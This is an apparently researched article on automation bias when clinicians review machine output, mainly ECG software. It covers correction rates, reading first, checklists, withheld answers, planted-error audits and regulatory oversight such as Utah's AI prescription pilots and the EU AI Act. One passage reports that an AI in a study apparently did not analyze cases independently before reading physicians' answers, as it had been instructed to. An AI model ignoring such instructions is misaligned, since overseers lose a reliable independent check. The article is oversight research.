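Articles on automation bias often state that wrong advice from medical software raises the risk of a wrong decision by 26%. Rosbach and colleagues attribute the figure to Lyell and Coiera's *Automation bias and verification complexity* (2017), but it appears to come from an earlier review by Goddard and colleagues (2012). The pooled studies included some on ECG reading, so the 26% isn't independent evidence that the ECG findings apply elsewhere. Lyell and Coiera found that few studies had tested automation bias against a control group.

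The 26% is a relative increase. If readers without software would make a wrong decision in 40% of cases, wrong advice would raise that to about 50%. It doesn't mean that people accept 26% of wrong advice. The same calculation gives very different results in the studies that allow a comparison with unaided readers:

| Readers and task | Right unaided | Right after the machine's error | Relative rise in wrong answers |
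|---|---|---|---|
| Pathologists, lung tissue (Guo and colleagues) | 28% | 22% | 9% |
| Fellows, ECGs (Novotny and colleagues, estimated) | 42% | 35% | 13% |
| Residents, ECGs (Tsai and colleagues) | 57% | 48% | 19% |
| Dermatology physicians, written questions (Chanda and colleagues) | 52% | 34% | 39% |
| Screening readers, cancers missed by AI (*Augmentation or erosion?*) | 71% | 39% | 110% |

The percentages vary too much across these settings for one figure to describe them all. The pathologists had the smallest rise partly because they would have been wrong in most of these cases anyway, while the screening readers could have found most of the missed cancers without the AI. The studies also differ in whether the errors were real and whether readers had to give an answer first.

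But in all five, readers did worse after a machine error than they did unaided, so the errors did more than deprive them of correct advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a similar result in a simulated study of 223 health professionals, who were less accurate when the AI was wrong than when they worked unaided.

### How does reviewing text, code or plans differ from reading an ECG?

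An ECG reader looks for a limited set of findings. Chiu and colleagues covered a large part of the vocabulary in the Cedars-Sinai reports with 69 terms, and a reader can work through a checklist of rhythm, intervals and wave shapes. An AI-written program or plan can fail in ways that nobody has listed, which probably makes omission errors harder to catch. A reviewer may read every line of a program and not notice that a security check is missing, or approve each step of a plan that leaves out an important risk.

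An ECG also fits on a page, and a reader can compare the printed diagnosis with the tracing within seconds. Checking a long report may require opening every source it cites, and checking a program may require working out how it interacts with thousands of lines of other code. Lyell and Coiera found automation bias in single tasks that were hard to verify, although researchers had mainly associated it with people doing several tasks at once. If difficulty of verification is the cause, reviewers of long AI-written documents should be more vulnerable than ECG readers. This needs to be tested on such documents, because the studies Lyell and Coiera reviewed typically involved diagnosis.

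*Augmentation or erosion?* offers a similar explanation for why AI has helped more with finding cancers and adenomas than with open-ended diagnosis. A physician can quickly inspect a marked spot on an image, but checking a whole diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. The review presents this as a hypothesis, since the trials didn't measure how physicians checked the AI's advice.

The lack of an agreed right answer makes the correction rate hard to define. Experts can usually agree whether an ECG shows atrial fibrillation. But *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that experts who assessed GPT-4's descriptions of 184 diseases for use in teaching judged 56.0% sufficient, 28.3% partly deficient and 15.8% inadequate. A reviewer who approves a partly deficient description may have missed an error or reasonably decided that the description was good enough.

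With newer AI, it is also harder to tell which errors a reviewer inherited from the machine. ECG researchers can hide the machine's reading and give the same tracing to comparable readers. The equivalent for AI-written code is to ask comparable programmers to write the program themselves, but their versions may have little in common with the AI's. Researchers could instead study one specific fault, such as a function that fails when a list is empty. They would compare how many programmers make that mistake when writing the function with how many leave it in place when reviewing the AI's version.

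Other differences could make review easier. A programmer can run and test AI-written code, which provides evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's impression of the text. The examination of the heart's arteries that settled the diagnosis in Southern and Arnsten's case provided the same kind of evidence. A test is weaker evidence if the same AI wrote it, because the AI may have misunderstood the task in the same way both times. The reviewer is also often the person who requested the work and, like a primary reader who knows the patient, may notice that the result doesn't fit the circumstances.

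Plans are probably the hardest to study, because a plan's mistakes may appear only after someone carries it out. Even then, a bad outcome doesn't prove that the plan was wrong, and nobody can observe what would have happened under a plan the reviewer rejected. Researchers could use simulated tasks with known hazards to compare people who review an AI's plan with people who make their own. The correction rates for ECGs and lung slides can't substitute for that experiment, because in those tasks the right answer already existed and the reviewer only had to recognize it.

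## What makes human review catch more errors?

Researchers have tested several changes to human review, but no one seems to have shown that any of them makes physicians correct more ECG machine errors in everyday practice. Most also have drawbacks. Answering before seeing the machine's reading protects people from some of its errors but also makes them less likely to accept its correct answers. Checklists take time, and withholding the machine's doubtful answers can lead clinicians to leave patients untreated. Whatever a hospital tries, it needs to measure how often reviewers correct the machine's errors, because a high approval rate can mean either that the machine is good or that the reviewers are careless.

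### Reading first and seeing the machine's answer second

Physicians who interpret an ECG before they see the computer's interpretation can compare the two. This should keep them from adopting some of the computer's errors, though not errors they also made on their own.

Grauer, Kravitz and colleagues (1989), in *Potential Benefits Of A Computer ECG Interpretation System For Primary Care Physicians*, had two primary care physicians with an interest in ECGs and two expert readers interpret 115 ECGs from patients admitted to a Florida hospital. All four first wrote their own interpretations, knowing only each patient's age and sex. They then got these back with the computer's reading attached and could change them.

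| | Primary care physicians | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretations changed, out of 230 | 103 (45%) | 90 (39%) |
| Individual changes | 132 | 114 |
| Changes towards the computer's reading | 90% | 79% |
| Changes towards an expert's reading | 50% | 63% |
| Changes away from an expert's reading | 17% | 30% |
| Clinically important changes | 14 | 6 |

(For the experts, the comparison is with the other expert.)

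The primary care physicians' readings moved towards the experts' readings three times as often as they moved away. This suggests that the computer helped them, but the study had no independent reference standard, and the experts' readings also moved towards the computer's. If both experts adopt the same wrong statement from the printout, they agree with each other more and are less accurate.

Reading the ECG before seeing the computer's printout may have helped with omission errors. Eight of the ECGs showed a probable or definite acute heart attack, and the computer did not strongly indicate one on three of them. Neither primary care physician overlooked any of the eight, although they were sometimes less definite than the experts. But nobody in the study saw the printout first, so we can't tell whether the order made the difference. Grauer and colleagues suspected that writing down their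 own answers first made the readers defensive about them.

Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, did compare the two orders. They asked 19 veterinary radiologists to look for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw an AI's answers from the start, and eight had to record their own answers first. On the findings that radiologists usually agree about, the results were:

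| | AI shown from the start | Own answer first |
|---|---|---|
| Correct when the AI was right | 96% | 94% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |

Both differences are small enough to be due to chance. If they are real, answering first raises accuracy by four points when the AI is wrong and lowers it by two when the AI is right, so it improves overall accuracy only if the AI is wrong on more than a third of findings. This AI was wrong on about 6%. Answering first could still be worthwhile if the AI's errors are much more dangerous than the errors the AI prevents.

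The radiologists who answered before seeing the AI's answers later changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers, about 5% of those on which they had disagreed with the AI. They averaged about 190 seconds per X-ray, no longer than the other group.

Order also made little overall difference in a trial with a language model. In *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), 70 physicians worked through written cases. Those who consulted the AI first scored 85%, compared with 82% for those who consulted it second, a difference that could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, though, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher (p = 0.026).

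The physicians who answered first had to paste their answers into the AI system. It was instructed to analyze the case independently before considering those answers, but the researchers saw signs that it didn't. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) addresses the same problem. An AI that has seen the physician's answer may repeat the physician's mistake, so the two opinions should stay separate until both are complete. ECG software's reading is already independent of the physician's, because the software prints it before any physician has written one.

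For ECGs, the main cost of reading first is probably time. Grauer and colleagues cite a 1978 estimate that cardiologists take 97 seconds to read an ECG manually, and a belief among some authorities that the computer could save 50% to 75% of that. At the hospital in Litell and colleagues' editorial, which recorded 24,000 emergency ECGs a year, losing that saving would cost about 320 to 485 hours. (Other specialists dispute that there is a saving, because checking every printed statement slows them down.)

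If a hospital hid the machine's reading only when it contained a high-stakes diagnosis, physicians would soon learn what a hidden reading meant, so the hospital would have to hide some normal readings too.

### Checklists and interactive aids

A checklist makes the reader return to parts of the tracing that a quick glance would miss. Sibbald, de Bruin and colleagues (2015), in *Why verifying diagnostic decisions with a checklist can help*, tested one on 16 cardiology residents while tracking their eye movements. Each resident interpreted 12 difficult ECGs and then checked each interpretation. For half of the ECGs, residents were told only to check silently, and for the other half, to go through rate, rhythm, axis, hypertrophy (thickened heart muscle), ischemia and intervals.

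The residents made an average of 1.5 errors per ECG. With the checklist they removed 0.27 of these (about 18%), compared with 0.04 (3%) without it. These figures are net of any new errors the residents introduced. Checking took 32 seconds with the checklist and 21 without it, or about 48 extra seconds for each additional error removed.

The eye tracking suggests that the checklist made the residents read the ECGs more thoroughly as well as more slowly. They looked at 65% of the leads instead of 55%, and made more small eye movements within each lead. In an earlier experiment by the same group, on examining the heart, a checklist helped only when clinicians could examine the simulated patient again, and not when they went through the list from memory.

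The residents were checking their own interpretations, so the study doesn't show how well a checklist catches errors in a machine's. A checklist might particularly help with omission errors, because a physician who has to check the intervals has a reason to notice a long QT interval that the software measured but left out of its diagnosis. In a routine queue of mostly normal ECGs, physicians would spend the same time on the checklist but have fewer errors to find.

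In *A decision support system and rule-based algorithm to augment the human interpretation*, Cairns, Bond and colleagues (2017) divided the work between person and machine. The reader answered a series of questions about the tracing, and the software then listed every diagnosis for which those answers met at least half the criteria. Readers were right on 51% of ECGs with this system and 43% without it, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.19).

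The system took an average of 630 seconds per ECG, compared with 109 for ordinary reading. Users got faster with practice, but the average exceeded the ten minutes in which a physician should interpret the ECG of a patient with chest pain. By Cairns and colleagues' counts, only 53 of the 139 lists (38%) contained the correct diagnosis, whereas the four proposals in Brno always did. The system also prompted readers to check for misplaced electrodes, but they got no better at detecting them.

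Another possibility is to mark the relevant segments of an ECG without suggesting a diagnosis. *Tell Me or Show Me?* (Grundgeiger, Dering and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 23 physicians at the University Hospital Würzburg. The physicians diagnosed 56% of ECGs correctly with no help, 66% with the relevant segments marked and 80% with a written diagnosis. Only the difference between 56% and 80% was statistically significant. The marks drew the physicians' eyes, but those who looked longer at the relevant segments were no more accurate. Many found the marks distracting and hard to ignore.

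The Würzburg experiment gave only correct help, so it can't show which kind of help is safer when the machine is wrong. Marks are risky because a reader may neglect whatever the machine didn't mark. When breast-screening readers could see the AI's prompts, they missed far more of the cancers it had overlooked.

Experiments outside medicine have found a similar trade-off. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people judged whether sentences were factually correct. They relied too much on the AI when they saw its verdict together with its reasoning or confidence. Showing only its search results avoided this, but they then did no better than without help. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people saw the AI's two best answers to questions on which it had low confidence. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 points when the AI was right, and they did no worse than unaided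 when it was wrong. Showing two answers may therefore be a reasonable compromise when the machine's confidence is low.

### Withholding the machine's answer when it is unsure

If wrong answers mislead people, software could withhold answers that are likely to be wrong, an approach called selective prediction. Gitau (2026), in *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?*, argues that it is both honest and clinically responsible for a medical AI to decline to classify an ambiguous case. But the approach depends on clinicians then deciding as well as they would have without the AI.

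Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested that assumption on 259 clinicians in nine US states. The cases came from 45 hospital patients with acute respiratory failure, who were dangerously short of breath. Each patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, any combination of these or none. The clinicians had to decide on a separate treatment for each condition.

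Every clinician treated three patients without AI, then six more with an AI that scored the likelihood of each condition from 0 to 100. The study randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see all the scores. For the other 134, the software hid the wrong scores, plus a few correct ones to imitate an imperfect system, and displayed a message that the model "defers to you". These clinicians first had to confirm that they understood the message to mean that the AI might or might not have rated the condition as likely.

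The table covers only the conditions on which the software would withhold its score:

| Treatment decisions | No AI | Score shown | Score withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Treated a condition that was absent | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Left a real condition untreated | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the wrong scores instead of showing them eliminated the extra unnecessary treatments but made no difference to missed treatments. Clinicians still left about 42% of real conditions untreated, compared with 31% when they worked without AI.

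(The figures for withheld scores don't quite fit together. If clinicians were wrong on 41% of absent conditions and 42% of real ones, they can't have been wrong on 45% overall. Jabbour and colleagues estimated each figure with a separate statistical model, which probably explains the mismatch.)

Clinicians may have taken the missing AI score as a sign that the condition was absent, even though they had confirmed that it was not such a sign. They could still see the scores for the other conditions, which may have drawn their attention to those. The rate of missed treatments rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used such tools, compared with two points among those who had. Experience with the tools might therefore solve the problem, but the clinicians who had it were also older and more often physicians, among other differences.

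The comparison with unaided work is less reliable than the one between the two AI groups, because the unaided cases always came first. A real system would probably also do worse than this one, which used the correct diagnoses to decide what to hide. Real software would have to rely on its own confidence estimates, so it would still show high-confidence errors and might hide many more correct answers.

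If the computer leaves a diagnosis off an ECG report, the physician may take the result as normal. A request such as "rhythm uncertain: check for P waves" would give the physician something specific to check, but no one seems to have tested whether it would prevent missed diagnoses.

### Asking a specialist before starting treatment

The Swedish study of false atrial fibrillation labels led to a proposal that specialists check high-stakes readings before treatment begins. Unlike a cardiologist's routine overread, this check would come early enough to keep a patient from starting an unnecessary blood thinner. It also draws on the primary care physicians' experience, since cardiologists corrected all nine false labels sent to them.

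The workload for cardiologists looks manageable. The 31 centers had 988 patients with a machine diagnosis of atrial fibrillation or flutter in six months. A cardiologist who spent 97 seconds on each ECG could read one from every such patient in about 27 hours, or roughly an hour a week for a region of 200,000 people.

Twelve patients started blood thinners because of a false label. If the cardiologist corrected 72% of false labels, as overreaders did in Anh and colleagues' study, the check would spare eight or nine of them and take about three hours of reading per patient spared. The number might be lower, because a physician had already missed the error on each of these ECGs. It might be higher if the cardiologist could talk to the treating physician, since cardiologists corrected 94% of false labels in their own patients.

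The cardiologist would also see 899 correct labels. If the cardiologist wrongly rejected 1% of them, nine patients would lose a correct diagnosis, about as many as the check would spare from unnecessary treatment. If the cardiologist disagrees with a label, the patient should therefore have another ECG or a longer recording before the diagnosis is settled. The region could also limit the check to patients about to start treatment, leaving out those with a long-established diagnosis.

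A request to a specialist should ask an open question, such as "What is the rhythm?", and leave out the machine's answer. Otherwise the specialist, like any other overreader, has a finished diagnosis to approve.

Atrial fibrillation suits this approach because treatment can usually wait a day or two. If an untreated patient has a 5% risk of stroke per year, the risk during a two-day wait is about 0.03%. A patient with a blocked artery can't wait that long, so the specialist would have to be available within minutes.

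### Measuring the check

Hospitals can measure the correction rate directly by planting errors. They would take old ECGs with well-established diagnoses, attach wrong machine readings and mix them into the reviewers' queue, with a safeguard to keep the results out of patients' records. Airport security similarly inserts images of fake weapons into X-rays of bags.

The planted errors should be ones that the software has made, because invented mistakes may be too easy to spot. They should also be rare, so that reviewers don't become more suspicious than usual. If one ECG in 100 carried a planted error, a cardiologist who read 10,000 a year would see 100 of them. If the cardiologist corrected 70, the 95% confidence interval for the correction rate would run from about 60% to 79%. With only 20 planted errors, the interval would be about twice as wide.

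The hospital should also give the same ECGs to comparable readers without the machine's reading, to find out how many of the uncorrected errors are inherited.

Planted errors can only be of kinds that somebody has already recognized. To find other kinds, experts can reread the ECGs from a random sample of signed reports without seeing the machine's reading or the signed one. This takes more work, because most reports are correct. If the machine is wrong on 10% of ECGs and reviewers correct 70% of its errors, experts must reread 1,000 ECGs to find 100 machine errors, including the 30 that reviewers left uncorrected. At 97 seconds per ECG, that takes one expert about 27 hours.

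Hospitals also need to know how often reviewers change correct readings to incorrect ones. A department that praised its physicians only for corrections would encourage them to change too many readings. But incentives can help. In *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025), an experiment with 180 people, a payment scheme designed to discourage over-reliance on AI significantly reduced it.

### Why approval rates can't show that a machine is safe

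If a machine is wrong in 5% of cases, a reviewer who catches every error agrees with it 95% of the time, while one who approves everything without looking agrees 100% of the time. The machine therefore looks more accurate with the careless reviewer if accuracy is measured by agreement.

If reviewers never reject a correct answer, the rate of disagreement is the machine's error rate multiplied by the share of errors that they notice. A target of 95% agreement therefore allows very different machines to pass, depending on who reviews them. This table borrows correction rates from earlier studies to show how much it matters:

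| Reviewers with the same correction rate as | Errors corrected | Highest machine error rate that still gives 95% agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Cardiologists with their own patients | 94% | 5.3% |
| Overreading cardiologists | 72% | 6.9% |
| Swedish primary care physicians | 53% | 9.4% |
| Pathologists using PulmoFoundation | 22% | 23% |

Utah is using a target of this kind. In October 2026 the state approved a pilot in which an AI from the company Nolla Health writes first prescriptions for acne, as Bruce (2026) reported in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) describes three stages:

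1. For the first 100 patients, two physicians independently review and approve every prescription before the patient gets it.
2. Up to the 500th patient, the AI issues prescriptions directly and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly.
3. After that, a physician reviews a 10% sample each month, along with every case that involves a side effect or that the AI passes to a physician.

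To move to the next stage, the company needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state.

The physicians in the first stage apparently work independently of each other, but ABC News doesn't say whether they choose a treatment before seeing the AI's prescription. If both see it first, both may accept the same mistake. The pilot would produce much better evidence if one of them prescribed from the patient's photographs and answers alone, which would be little extra work for 100 patients.

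Even if no serious adverse events occur in 100 patients, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. The first-stage rate would also be for the AI and two physicians together, so it wouldn't show how safe the AI is from the second stage on, when it prescribes before any physician has looked.

Acne is a sensible place to start because the treatments carry fairly little risk and a disappointing prescription is easy to change. The same target would be much more worrying for drugs that can cause serious harm.

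Utah's earlier pilot, in which the company Doctronic's AI renews existing prescriptions, has the same weakness. The company says its AI matches physicians' treatment plans 99% of the time, according to Deseret News (2026). About three months into the pilot, when a practitioner was still authorizing every request, Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported in its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that it knew of no serious safety incidents. Doctronic had also analyzed disagreements between its AI and the clinicians, and rated none as more than a "minor-to-moderate risk". But that analysis can't include the most worrying errors, which are the ones the clinicians approved.

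A low approval rate is still a good reason to stop a pilot. If the rate is high, the state should run a blind test before removing the reviewers.

### What should a legal duty of human review specify?

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, which according to Gitau include diagnostic AI. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the current text. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people responsible must be able to:

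- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for faults
- "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on its output, which the Act calls automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a "stop" button or something similar.

The duty does not apply yet. According to *Article 14* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, it was postponed to December 2, 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and to August 2, 2028 for systems that are high-risk under Annex I, which covers products already subject to EU safety law.

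The EU's AI Act is unusual among laws in naming automation bias, but being aware of the bias may not do much to prevent it. Wrong advice from ChatGPT misled physicians in Pakistan even after 20 hours of training that included evaluating AI output. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue in *Automation bias in the AI Act* that the Act focuses on the providers of AI systems and doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. Even if a provider warns a hospital about automation bias, the hospital still decides how many ECGs each cardiologist has to read in an hour.

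Article 14 is more specific about systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. Nobody may act on a match unless at least two competent people have "separately verified and confirmed" it, with possible exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum. If each reviewer misses 28% of errors and their mistakes are unrelated, together they miss about 8%. But both reviewers may misidentify the same faces that the software does, in which case the second reviewer adds little.

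A review requirement would be more useful if it specified what the reviewer has to do and how to measure whether the review works. For ECGs, it could require a physician to record the rhythm before seeing the machine's diagnosis whenever the result might lead to treatment with a blood thinner. It could also require the review to happen before treatment and limit how many ECGs one person reads in a session. The hospital would have to measure and publish how many machine errors its reviewers correct and how many correct readings they change to wrong ones. Where review adds more errors than it removes, the law should allow the hospital to replace it with something better.

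#### Does the duty make bad systems acceptable?

Ben Green argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that requiring human oversight can do harm. Green surveyed 41 policies and found that they rely on people for tasks people generally can't do, such as reliably spotting an algorithm's mistakes. The policies then legitimize flawed systems, because an agency can answer criticism by pointing to the person who makes the final decision. That person may also take the blame for the system's errors. Green proposes that, before adopting an algorithm, an agency should have to justify using one at all, show evidence that its proposed oversight works, and submit both to public review.

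The ECG evidence supports Green's doubts about reviewers, but it also shows that review corrects some errors. Swedish primary care physicians accepted nearly half of the false labels but corrected 41 of them. In Smith and colleagues' study, physicians halved the number of wrong readings. A reviewer can also notice failures that nobody thought to test for, such as a batch of ECGs with the wrong patients' names.

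If physicians were no longer required to review ECG software's readings, hospitals would almost certainly keep using the software, because it saves time and improves physicians' average accuracy. The software's errors would remain, so there is a good case for keeping the requirement and improving the review.

Green's objection is stronger when the promise of review is the reason for allowing a system at all. When Utah's medical licensing board objected to the Doctronic pilot, the state refused to suspend it. According to the law firm Hooper Lundy, the state said the platform was "operating safely at the standard of care" and noted that licensed physicians were overseeing the current phase. That is a reasonable defense of the current phase, but to justify a later one with less oversight, the state would need to know how often the AI is wrong when nobody corrects it.
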